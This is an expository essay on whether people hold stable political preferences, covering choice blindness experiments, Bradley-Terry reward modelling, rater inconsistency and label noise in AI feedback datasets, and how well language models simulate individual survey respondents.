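Bet A pays $3.95 on average (0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1), almost the same as bet B's $3.94 (0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2). Suppose a woman prefers A when choosing between them, but values A at $3.50 and B at $5, and will buy or sell at those prices. If she owns B, a trader can give her A in exchange, which she prefers, then buy A from her for $3.50 and sell B back to her for $5. She owns B again but has lost $1.50.

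No single ranking of the two bets explains both her choice and her prices. The usual explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often don't have a complete ranking, and build one from whatever seems relevant at the time. By the same reasoning, a voter might choose one candidate in a direct comparison but give the other a higher score out of 100. An assistant would then learn a different preference depending on whether it asked for a choice or a score.

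Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes because constructed preferences still carry some information about what a person cares about. They argue that someone who prefers A to B in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference that researchers can measure and a model could reasonably learn. Measuring it requires observing the person in a range of contexts and separating reasons the person would stand by from surface features, such as whether a question mentions a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent death rate. An assistant can't do either if it has heard a user discuss a policy only once.

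### Secretly reversing people's answers

In choice blindness experiments, researchers secretly change a person's answer and see whether the person notices. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a Swedish park how far they agreed with 12 statements. Some people rated general moral principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When they turned the page, a glued slip of paper came away, reversing the meaning of some statements but leaving the ratings in place. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which now meant the opposite.

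People corrected 44 percent of the reversals on principles and 50 percent of those on current issues, including some that they mentioned only when the experimenters questioned them afterwards. 69 percent of participants missed at least one reversal. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the recorded explanations and agreed that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People corrected reversals of strong answers more often, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals when they had chosen the end of the scale.

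Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a larger deception during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. They gave 113 voters a survey on 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions, then swapped each person's answer sheet for one that favoured the other side. Voters corrected 22 percent of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenters then added up the answers with each voter, and 92 percent accepted a total that placed them with the opposing coalition. On a 100-point scale, their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 points toward that total, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers the experimenters had not altered.

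Hall and colleagues concluded that 48 percent of these voters were willing to consider changing sides. That figure includes 12 percent who were undecided both before and after the experiment, 19 percent who went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 6 percent who went from undecided to supporting one. Only 10 percent switched from one coalition to the other. The experimenters revealed the trick immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether any of these changes would have lasted until election day.

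### Changes that last a week

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues report two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 participants. They moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the scale and kept this secret for a week. Participants corrected 48 and 50 percent of the reversals. When they answered the same questions again a few minutes later, they took the opposite side from their original answer on 73 and 67 percent of the questions where they had accepted a reversal. A week later they still did so on 41 and 47 percent, compared with 12 and 17 percent of the questions that the experimenters had not altered.

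This comparison makes the effect look larger than it was. People tended to accept reversals on questions where they had been less confident, and they might have changed more of those answers anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the reversed answers and all the unaltered ones, because the experimenters chose at random which answers to reverse. In the first experiment, participants accepted 52 percent of the reversals and corrected 48 percent. A week later, 41 percent of the accepted ones and 10 percent of the corrected ones were on the opposite side. Together, that is 0.52 × 41 + 0.48 × 10, or 26 percent of all reversed answers, compared with 12 percent of unaltered ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 27 percent, compared with 17. The reversals therefore changed which side people took a week later on between 10 and 14 answers in every 100. That is far fewer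 than 41 or 47, but still a lot for a single false report of what someone had said.

The effect was larger when people had to give reasons. Half the participants only read out their supposed answers, while the other half also explained them. In the combined estimates from both experiments, answers that people had accepted and explained differed from the originals by about 20 points on a 100-point scale a week later, compared with about 10 points for answers they had only read out. How long they spent explaining made no clear difference. If an assistant misremembered a user's view and asked her to explain the mistaken version, she might therefore come closer to holding it.

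On the unaltered questions, the same people's average position hardly moved in a week. A short panel survey would have recorded most of these answers as settled opinions, although a false report could change some of them. Agreement on a retest shows that an answer lasts under normal conditions, but not that it would survive pressure.

### Limits of the Swedish results

One objection is that people notice the change but are too polite, or too unsure of themselves, to say so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped photographs that people had chosen and measured their pupils, which widen when something surprises them. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported a swap, and participants often admitted later that they had noticed more than they reported. The choices concerned beauty, not politics, and the two experiments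 had only 64 participants in total. Politeness also doesn't easily explain why people gave changed answers on a fresh questionnaire a week later, though some may have wanted to appear consistent.

Accepting a false answer on an issue doesn't always change a person's vote. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the Swedish election study before Argentina's 2015 presidential runoff. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people detected 40 percent of the altered answers they discussed, and none who supported a candidate switched to the other. In an online version with about 3,100 participants, people detected 45 percent of the altered answers. Afterwards, 5 percent of these people changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 percent of a control group, a difference that chance could explain.

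In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) altered people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to look more moderate shortly before the 2016 election. People corrected only 12 percent of the changes they discussed in person, and 41 percent online. Most then explained why they were so open-minded, but their overall judgments of the candidates didn't change. Opinions about whom to support seem firmer than the opinions on issues or character that are supposed to justify them. This matches the panel surveys, in which party loyalty outlasts views on policy.

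People are also more likely to notice altered answers on issues they care about. In the Argentine online study, they detected about 25 percent of changes to weakly held answers, and the rate was more than 40 points higher for the most strongly held. Government supporters were especially good at catching changes on social programmes and the distribution of wealth, and opposition supporters on corruption. Part of the rise with strength may be an artefact, because the program moved every altered answer to just past the midpoint, which was a much bigger change for someone who had agreed completely than for someone who had agreed slightly. The difference between the two camps is harder to explain this way, and it supports Converse's idea that different people have firm opinions on different issues.

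General interest in politics was a poor guide to who would notice. Swedish voters who called themselves politically engaged missed as many changes as other voters did, and in the 2018 experiments, confidence in a particular answer predicted correction while political involvement did not. An assistant would therefore learn more from asking how sure a user is about foreign aid than from asking how closely she follows politics. (The problem isn't limited to politics: among people rating the outputs of language models, Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that 91 percent of 200 swapped choices went undetected.)

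### Rival arguments and shifts in the average

Wording experiments usually give each person only one side's language, whereas in politics people often hear both. *Framing Theory* (Chong and Druckman 2007) describes a survey question about letting a hate group hold a rally. 85 percent were in favour when the question began by mentioning the importance of free speech, and 45 percent when it began by mentioning the risk of violence. But Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) found that when people heard competing arguments together, their answers followed their own values more closely. An assistant could therefore present the best case on each side before recording an answer. Whether that answer would represent the user better than her first reaction depends partly on the value of deliberation.

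A shift in the average is also weak evidence of whether individuals have views. Rugg's result could come from 100 people who each have a fixed level of tolerance for speeches against democracy. The 54 least tolerant would forbid the speeches, and the 25 most tolerant would allow them. The other 21 dislike the speeches too much to say "allow", but not enough to say "forbid". Changing the word would move the result by 21 points even though everyone's position is fixed. If all 100 people had answered by tossing a coin, changing the word would have made no difference, although none of them had a view.

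Experiments on separate groups can't show which of these people a particular user resembles. The Public Affairs Act study shows that people can give an opinion on a law without having had one before, but not how often they do so with real laws, which they may have read about or felt the effects of. Choice blindness experiments do follow individuals, but they start with an answer that the person may have formed on the spot. A person who corrects a reversed answer may simply remember where she put her mark, while one who misses the reversal may have a real leaning but have trusted the sheet of paper more than her memory.

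A better test would be to ask the same person about the same policy in different words and settings, weeks apart, without reminding her of her earlier answers. This still couldn't prove that she had a view before the first interview, which might have prompted her to form one. But for an assistant, it matters more whether she will give the same answer the next time the subject comes up. If a user says during a conversation about the budget that she wants to cut foreign aid, the assistant could ask again when she is reading about a famine. It shouldn't quote her earlier remark, since the Swedish experiments suggest that she might defend it simply because she believed it was hers.

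## Repeated ratings in the feedback used to train models

Panel surveys routinely ask the same person the same question more than once, but AI developers rarely do this when collecting feedback for training. Most datasets of human feedback contain one judgment from each rater on each pair of answers, and developers treat that judgment as the rater's preference. A reward model learns from these single judgments how much better one answer is than another.

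It usually does so with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model gives every answer a utility, *u*, and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

If options A and B have equal utility, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. If A's utility is higher by 1.10, its chance rises to 75 percent, and if it is higher by 3, to 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

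Suppose answer A argues for cutting foreign aid and answer B argues for increasing it. In one dataset, 100 people compare the two once each, and 75 firmly prefer A while 25 firmly prefer B. In another, one person compares them 100 times and chooses A 75 times. If *p* is the chance of choosing A, the probability of the recorded choices is p⁷⁵ × (1 − p)²⁵ in both cases. This probability is highest at *p* = 0.75, so both datasets give a gap of ln 3, or 1.10.

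The fitted utilities are therefore the same whether 100 people with firm views split 75 to 25 or one person wavers between the options in that ratio. Asking each member of the group to judge the same comparison again would help tell firm views from wavering. People with firm views would all repeat their choice, whereas 100 people who each wavered 75 to 25 would repeat it only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

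Training a separate reward model for each user stops the developer from mixing up people who disagree, but the developer still needs to repeat comparisons. If a user always chooses A over B, the fitted gap between her scores for the two keeps growing until the developer limits it, while a waverer's gap settles at 1.10. After a single comparison, though, both users have probably chosen A, so their records look identical.

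How developers ask people for their preferences also affects the answers they get. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare a vehicle's short drives in a simple game. They tried three ways to make people's choices fit a chosen formula: showing them the quantities in it, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. Each worked for at least one formula. They argue that ratings of language models are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences.

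### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types: genuine preferences, constructed preferences, non-attitudes and measurement artefacts. They consider only genuine preferences, which may still be somewhat unsettled, suitable for training as they stand. For constructed preferences, they advise developers to improve the question and interpret the answers cautiously. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. Measurement artefacts occur when a task is confusing or a rater misreads it, and they advise developers to fix the task or screen the raters.

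To see how often ratings conflict, they searched two existing datasets for raters who had scored similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each conversation opened with up to four models answering the same message, and the user rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI by how harmful they were.

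Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent). They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4 percent of pairs, far above the overall rate of 19.9 percent. A few very consistent raters supplying most of the pairs could explain the gap, but it is more likely that the median was calculated from a different set of pairs. In a robustness check, they counted 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM and found 54.9 percent inconsistent, which is close to the median rater's rate.

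The 19.9 percent figure is safer because the larger pool seems to require only that the prompts be similar, not the answers. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four answers to an opening message make six pairs, so the opening answers alone could produce up to about 48,000 pairs. If these make up most of the pool, most of its "inconsistencies" are people giving different scores to different answers, as the task asked them to do.

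The PluriHarms rate also needs careful reading, because all 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the requests differ in ways that should affect the ratings. In one pair, one request is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the remaining three pairs to be the same request in different words. In those three, 29 percent of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. The share that differed by more than 30 points was 5 percent for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives and 24 percent for two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which one rater scored 100 and 0.

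### The 44 identical pairs

In 44 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the rater had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt from the same model. The researchers classified these by hand.

| Content of the exchange | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
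| Facts | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Taste or personal judgment | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requests for a piece of work | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 44 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One rater scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive. The single case in the last column is one of the few political ones. In it, a chatbot agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, and the rater scored its answer at 63 and 85.

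Only four of the table's cases concern contested values, so it offers very little evidence about politics. It also can't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because every case was selected for being inconsistent. The link between content and category is partly a result of how the researchers classified the cases. They decided what counted as a non-attitude largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such an exchange, and they thought no one could about greetings.

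PRISM's design could also explain some of the conflicting scores. Users rated answers side by side, so the same greeting might have scored badly next to a warmer one and well next to a worse one. After the opening message, the user's favourite model gave two answers at every turn, and it could produce the same text twice. Some of the 44 may therefore be duplicates rated on the same screen rather than on separate occasions. The whole task took 70 minutes on average, so even ratings from separate occasions were probably close together in time. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a slider adds noise, because it takes more thought than picking the better of two answers.

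### Filtering out inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues next asked whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers take from ratings. For this they used a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated items. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater:

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

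A value near 1 means the theme doesn't affect how much the rater's scores vary. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the noise is biased toward leniency and won't cancel out.

Another explanation is that the measure counts careful judgment as inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who gives a low score to a question about the warning signs of self-harm and a high score to a request for methods looks less consistent, and has a lower average, than someone who scores every request about self-harm at 90.

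Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, which called a request harmful if most members scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of 150 requests (11.3 percent), and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11 (7.3 percent). The paper's most prominent claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. That figure appears to be the sum of the two percentages, but only the first measures the effect of keeping the consistent raters. Nobody knows which verdicts were right, and the researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

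### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Wu adapted choice blindness experiments to test how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and explained some of their choices. Four times per worker, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers failed to detect 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

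The workers' explanations suggest that many had not simply adopted the swapped answer. In 34.5 percent of cases, the reasons they gave described the answer they had originally chosen, even though they hadn't reported a swap. In 21 percent the reasons described the swapped answer, and in 35.5 percent they were too vague to match either. Language models did most of this coding. Many of the choices were probably also close, since the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56 percent of pairs. In the Swedish experiments, people corrected about half the reversals of their own moral and political opinions, which suggests that people hold those opinions more firmly than their judgments of a chatbot's answers.

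The fact that 91 percent of swaps went undetected doesn't mean that 91 percent of labels are wrong, because in ordinary training nobody swaps the answers and the recorded label is the rater's first choice. To find out how much damage wrong labels would do, Wu reversed some of the labels at random in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained reward models on the result. In a model with 86 million parameters, reversing 16.3 percent of the labels halved the average gap between the scores for the preferred and rejected answers. In a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took 32.6 percent.

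Developers would probably not notice wrong labels, because they usually check how often the reward model ranks the preferred answer higher. In the smaller model, that rate fell by less than one percentage point when 10 percent of labels were wrong, and by 4.5 points when 30 percent were. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random reversals shrink the gap between two answers' fitted scores but don't change their order unless they reach half the labels. For example, if raters prefer A 75 percent of the time and 20 percent of the labels are reversed, A still wins 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65 percent, of the recorded comparisons. The gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62, but A still ranks first.

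Errors in real ratings are unlikely to be random, because people waver most when two answers seem equally good. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30 percent of pairs with the smallest gaps, both models lost nearly all their signal, while reversing the 30 percent with the largest gaps did little harm. This test is harsher than real life, since a wavering rater would reverse only some of the close pairs.

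### Repeated choices between kidney patients

Studies designed to repeat questions give better evidence on how individuals change. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked Americans and others recruited online which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney.

The patients differed in eight features, such as years of life gained, number of children and past drinking. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them hard to recognise. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions within two weeks.

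Depending on the case, people gave something other than their own more common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time. A panel survey compares two answers from the same person. If everyone is equally unstable, those answers would differ 11 percent of the time at the low end (2 × 0.06 × 0.94) and 32 percent at the high end (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). The high figure is close to the 35 percent who changed sides in Converse's panel, although the sessions here were days apart rather than two years.

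Keswani and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry model, in which a patient's utility is a weighted sum of the eight features, to each person's choices. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' utilities were closer. This instability is compatible with stable values, because the model predicts it even when a person's priorities stay the same. If the utilities differ by 0.5, the person has a 62 percent chance of choosing the higher-utility patient each time, so two answers to the same question would match only 53 percent of the time.

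However, some people's priorities seemed to shift. Models fitted to two sessions by the same person agreed slightly less as the time between the sessions grew. Some participants began relying on fewer features, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Others kept changing the weight they gave to each feature. Whether a model should follow these changes depends on why they happened, which can't be determined from the choices alone.

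Instability made people's choices harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues compared the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable with the 147 for whom both were stable. Neural networks trained on one person's choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a language model trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was 5 points. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because if someone gives their usual answer 80 percent of the time, no model can predict more than 80 percent of their answers. The individual models still made fewer errors than the shared one in every group, including the unstable one. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also rose with the number of choices made since training.

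In a smaller forerunner, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in another, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. People changed their answers to controversial cases about 10 to 18 percent of the time. In the 52-person study, answers were more than 99 percent stable on average when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, which fits the finding about close calls.

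Boerstler and colleagues also trained a model on each session and compared the models' predictions. Models of two sessions by the same person agreed on about 80 percent of all possible cases, while models of two different people agreed on about 74 percent. Knowing whose judgments were being predicted seems to have added very little. But this comparison understates how much people differ. The researchers fitted each model to all of a person's sessions when comparing different people, but to only one session when comparing people with themselves, and a model fitted to less data is noisier. Even a simulated person who followed fixed rules perfectly reached only about 88 percent agreement between sessions.

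### Noise models, averaging and inattention

Many engineers would reply that they already know how to handle noisy ratings. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives each rater a reliability, *k*:

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−k(u_A − u_B)))

This works well when many raters share one set of utilities. A rater whose choices often conflict with everyone else's gets a low *k* and counts for less, although the same may happen to someone who firmly disagrees with the majority. With a single person, there is nobody to compare against, and the data determine only the product of *k* and the gap. A reliable user with a gap of 1.10 will choose A as often as an unreliable user with a gap of 2.20 and half the *k*. The developer can't tell a weak preference from a strong one that the user reports unreliably, which is essentially the ambiguity that Converse and Achen disputed.

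The reply is partly right. A model can learn from other people that a question produces unstable answers, and then give less weight to one user's answer to it. That improves the estimate of how far to trust her answer, but it doesn't reveal what she thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues object that adding parameters also hides the practical difference between a non-attitude, which a developer should discard, and a constructed preference, which a developer could still learn from if the wording stayed the same.

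Averaging over many raters is a good answer when the target is a group and the errors are independent. It fails when everyone's errors lean the same way. The two reactor requests received average harm scores of 79.6 and 64.7, and more raters would only measure that 15-point gap more precisely. (The gap might be reasonable if readers saw a real difference between the requests, which a single researcher had judged equivalent.)

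To average one person's answers, a developer must ask the same question repeatedly. If a user chooses A 75 percent of the time, estimating that rate with a standard error of 10 points takes about 19 independent answers. Boerstler and colleagues accept that pooling can smooth out instability, but doubt that it suits tools tuned to one person's morals. The individual kidney models avoided the need for repetition by combining a person's answers to different questions, which worked because every choice involved the same eight features. Political issues don't share a set of features in this way, and the single ideological scale that Lauderdale and colleagues estimated explained only about a seventh of the variation in answers to a typical question.

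Inattention is a simpler explanation and probably accounts for some of the chatbot ratings. In one PRISM case, the model merely repeated the user's words, and the rater scored it 91 and 50. But inattention does not explain the kidney results well. Both studies removed people or sessions that failed attention checks, and in the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, people took longer over their unstable answers (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one case). Excluding quick answers did not raise stability. Paid raters can also be consistent when the question is narrow. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who judged how similar two answers were gave very stable scores when they later saw the same pair in reverse order.

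When an assistant serves only one user, there are no other raters to outvote her if she is careless. A developer can usually screen out careless workers and keep the rest of the dataset, but this doesn't work when the careless rater is the only person the assistant is for.

### From ratings to political opinions

None of these studies asked people to rate the same political answer again weeks later, so any conclusion about politics is indirect. The kidney choices are the closest parallel because, like many policy questions, they involve a trade-off between two goods. People chose consistently when their reasons favoured one patient and inconsistently when the reasons were balanced, much as Zaller's model predicts. But the patients were imaginary, and no party had told anyone which to favour. Someone who knows her party's position on health insurance can use it to give the same answer again,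 but the kidney raters had no such guide. On the other hand, two weeks leave little time for events to change anyone's mind, so political answers could be less stable over the years that an assistant might keep them.

Some evidence points to lasting individual differences in judgments closer to politics. Li and colleagues found that fitting safety models to individual raters significantly improved predictions of their harm ratings. Liberal raters tended to give lower scores than conservative ones, but demographic and psychological traits together explained only 2.3 percent of the variance, while features of the requests explained 27 percent. As with policy opinions, a developer would learn more from a person's own answers than from the group she belongs to.

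Ratings of chatbot answers are a weaker guide because they measure something other than agreement. In PRISM, the qualities that participants called important in the opening survey were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring an answer. Participants were also divided on whether a model should reflect their values at all. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of this at 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides.

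Suppose the user in the foreign aid example gives a thumbs-up to a summary of the case for cutting aid. She may agree with it, or she may be preparing to argue against it and value its clarity. A reward model trained on her ratings would raise the score of similar answers in either case. Even if she gave the same rating every time, her ratings could reflect a stable preference for good summaries rather than a stable view on aid.

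## How well models reproduce one person's opinions

A survey answer shows a person's opinion more directly than a thumbs-up on a chatbot's summary. To test whether a language model has learned someone's views, researchers can use it as a simulated respondent, telling it to answer survey questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

Park, Zou and colleagues did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), and updated the results with a newer model in November 2026. An AI interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life, work, family and politics. Participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey, filled in a personality questionnaire and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

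The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different amounts of this material in its prompt and had it predict each participant's first-round survey answers. They always withheld the answer to the question it was predicting. They dropped 27 questions that the interview had more or less asked already, which left 150.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Progress from commonest answer to retest agreement |
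|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics, party and ideology | 60.4% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Interview and survey answers, after fine-tuning | 75.2% | 79% |
| The participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The score of 72.8 percent is 92 percent of the participants' own retest agreement, but giving everyone the most common answer would already score 75 percent on that measure. The last column subtracts what a model can achieve without knowing anything about the individual, which lowers the result from 92 to 67 percent. On this adjusted measure, the demographic profile contributed little, even though it included the person's party and ideology.

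The fine-tuned result comes from Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. A standard statistical method without a language model also learned from other people's answers and scored 72.6 percent, about the same as Claude. Claude needed no such answers, which is an advantage for an assistant because nobody has surveyed the public about most of the bills a user might mention.

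On the 67 questions about political attitudes and voting, the simulation given both interview and survey answers matched 71 percent, while the participants themselves matched 78 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.41 for the simulation and 0.56 for the participants. Survey answers alone (0.36) predicted political views better than the interview alone (0.28), but the interview was better at predicting facts about people's lives. An assistant would therefore probably learn more about a user's politics by asking about political issues than by listening to her life story.

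Match rates can also look high on questions where most people agree. In the original version of the study, which used the older model GPT-4o, simulations matched 70 percent of answers about spending on foreign aid. But the correlation between simulated and real answers was only 0.34, about half the correlation between the answers people gave when asked twice. The simulations were much worse at identifying who wanted more aid than at predicting a typical American's answer.

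Giving Claude people's interview and survey answers did not help it predict their choices with money in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with those answers and 0.27 with only demographics, compared with 0.28 for a guess that everyone would make the average choice. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The success with survey questions may therefore not extend to predicting what people would do.

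### Whether retest agreement is a ceiling

A model could predict a person's answers better than the person's own earlier answers do. A retest compares two answers, either of which may differ from the person's usual one. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be wrong only when the answer it was trying to predict differed from it.

If a yes-or-no question has 80 percent retest agreement and everyone gives their usual answer with the same probability *p*, then *p* can be calculated. Two answers match when both are the usual one or neither is, so *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.8, which gives *p* = 0.887. A model that always predicted each person's usual answer would therefore be right 88.7 percent of the time, well above the 80 percent retest agreement.

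If instead 60 percent of people have fixed views and 40 percent answer by coin toss, retest agreement is again 80 percent, because half of the coin-tossers repeat their answer by luck. A perfect model would correctly predict everyone with fixed views and half of the coin-tossers, so it would also score 80 percent. As long as each person's answers on different occasions are independent, any other mix of firm and wavering people with the same retest agreement puts the limit on a model's accuracy between 80 and 88.7 percent.

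How much personalization can improve predictions therefore depends on why people's answers are unstable. If Converse's coin-toss model is right, 80 percent is the highest score a model can reach on this question. If the instability is noise around real opinions, as Achen argued, the score could still rise by almost nine points, and more data about the person could help.

On the 52 yes-or-no questions in Park and colleagues' study, participants gave the same answer when asked again 88.4 percent of the time. By the same calculation, the best possible score for a model is between 88.4 and 93.8 percent. The fine-tuned model scored 86.1 percent, which is about 2 to 8 points short.

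Two answers per person can't narrow that range, and neither can three, because in both cases above 70 percent of people would give the same answer all three times. Over four interviews, 62 percent would give the same answer every time if everyone wavered equally, and 65 percent would if some people answered at random. Researchers would need a large panel interviewed at least four times to detect a difference that small.

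The calculation also ignores memory, which can raise retest agreement without making people's views any firmer. Park and colleagues suspect that this happened to some extent, because answers to 108 of 131 questions were more strongly correlated over two weeks than the questions' estimated reliability in earlier panels would suggest. If so, the true limit could be lower than the range above. On the other hand, the simulations predicted answers from the same round as the interview and survey answers in their prompts, so a passing mood could have affected both and made the predictions look better. (Scoring them against the second round left the ranking of the methods unchanged.)

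Correcting the correlations for unreliable answers gives another estimate of what the model is missing. Like Achen's method, this correction assumes that everyone has a true position. After the correction, simulations given a two-hour interview and some 200 survey answers correlated with people's positions at 0.74 on questions with ordered options and 0.82 on yes-or-no questions. Squaring these figures shows that the simulations explained 55 and 67 percent of the variation, so under Achen's assumption they left a third or more of the differences between people's lasting views unexplained.

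Some of the simulations' errors seem to come from inconsistency in people's own answers. Political moderates, people who hadn't finished high school and people with very low incomes were among the hardest to predict, and their answers changed most over the two weeks.

### Fixed answers for people who waver

When the researchers ran the interview-based simulations of 200 participants twice, the two runs gave the same answer to 96 percent of questions, while the participants themselves had repeated only 80 percent of their answers. In a similar test with GPT-4o, the simulations were less consistent, repeating 79 percent of their answers compared with the participants' 81 percent. These similar overall rates don't mean that each simulation changed its answers on the same questions as its participant.

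The usual way of scoring simulations favors consistent answers. If the user in the foreign aid example says "increase" 60 percent of the time and "cut" otherwise, a simulation that always says "increase" will match 60 percent of her answers. One that gives both answers at random in the same proportions as she does will match only 52 percent (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer who picks the higher-scoring version will therefore remove her wavering from the model.

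The fixed version omits that she is nearly evenly divided. An assistant that relied on it would recommend the candidate who supports more aid as confidently to her as to someone who had never doubted the policy. The assistant would also have no reason to mention the considerations that lead her to say "cut" on other days.

Developers could keep some of this information by storing probabilities instead of answers. When Park and colleagues asked Claude how likely each answer was, its probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70 percent likely were right about 70 percent of the time. Forecasts based on the interview and survey answers had 28 percent less squared error than forecasting the sample's overall split for everyone, compared with a 3 percent reduction for forecasts based on demographics.

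A predicted probability of 60 percent is ambiguous, because the user may waver or may have a firm view that the model hasn't learned. Asking her more than once is the only way to tell.

### Exaggerated links between opinions

Simulated respondents also tend to have more orderly political views than real people. When Claude had only demographic profiles, the correlations between answers to pairs of survey questions were 2.83 times as strong as among the participants. When it had the interview and survey answers, the correlations were still 1.74 times as strong.

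Any method that makes a best guess at people's answers will exaggerate the correlations between issues to some extent. Lauderdale and colleagues attributed about 14 percent of the variation in a typical answer to ideology, so answers on two different issues correlate at about 0.14. If a model reproduced the ideological part perfectly but only half of the remaining, issue-specific variation, the correlation would rise to 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.43), or 0.25, because ideology would make up a larger share of the variation in each answer. The statistical method that Park and colleagues tested made correlations 1.45 times too strong, so best guesses explain part of the exaggeration by language models, and something about the models themselves probably explains the rest.

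European data show the same tendency. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used profiles from the European Social Survey to simulate 500 people from each of 28 countries, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones on 15 attitude questions. The profile, which included the person's country and personal values, explained 19 percent of the variation in the real answers. It accounted for 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's simulated answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

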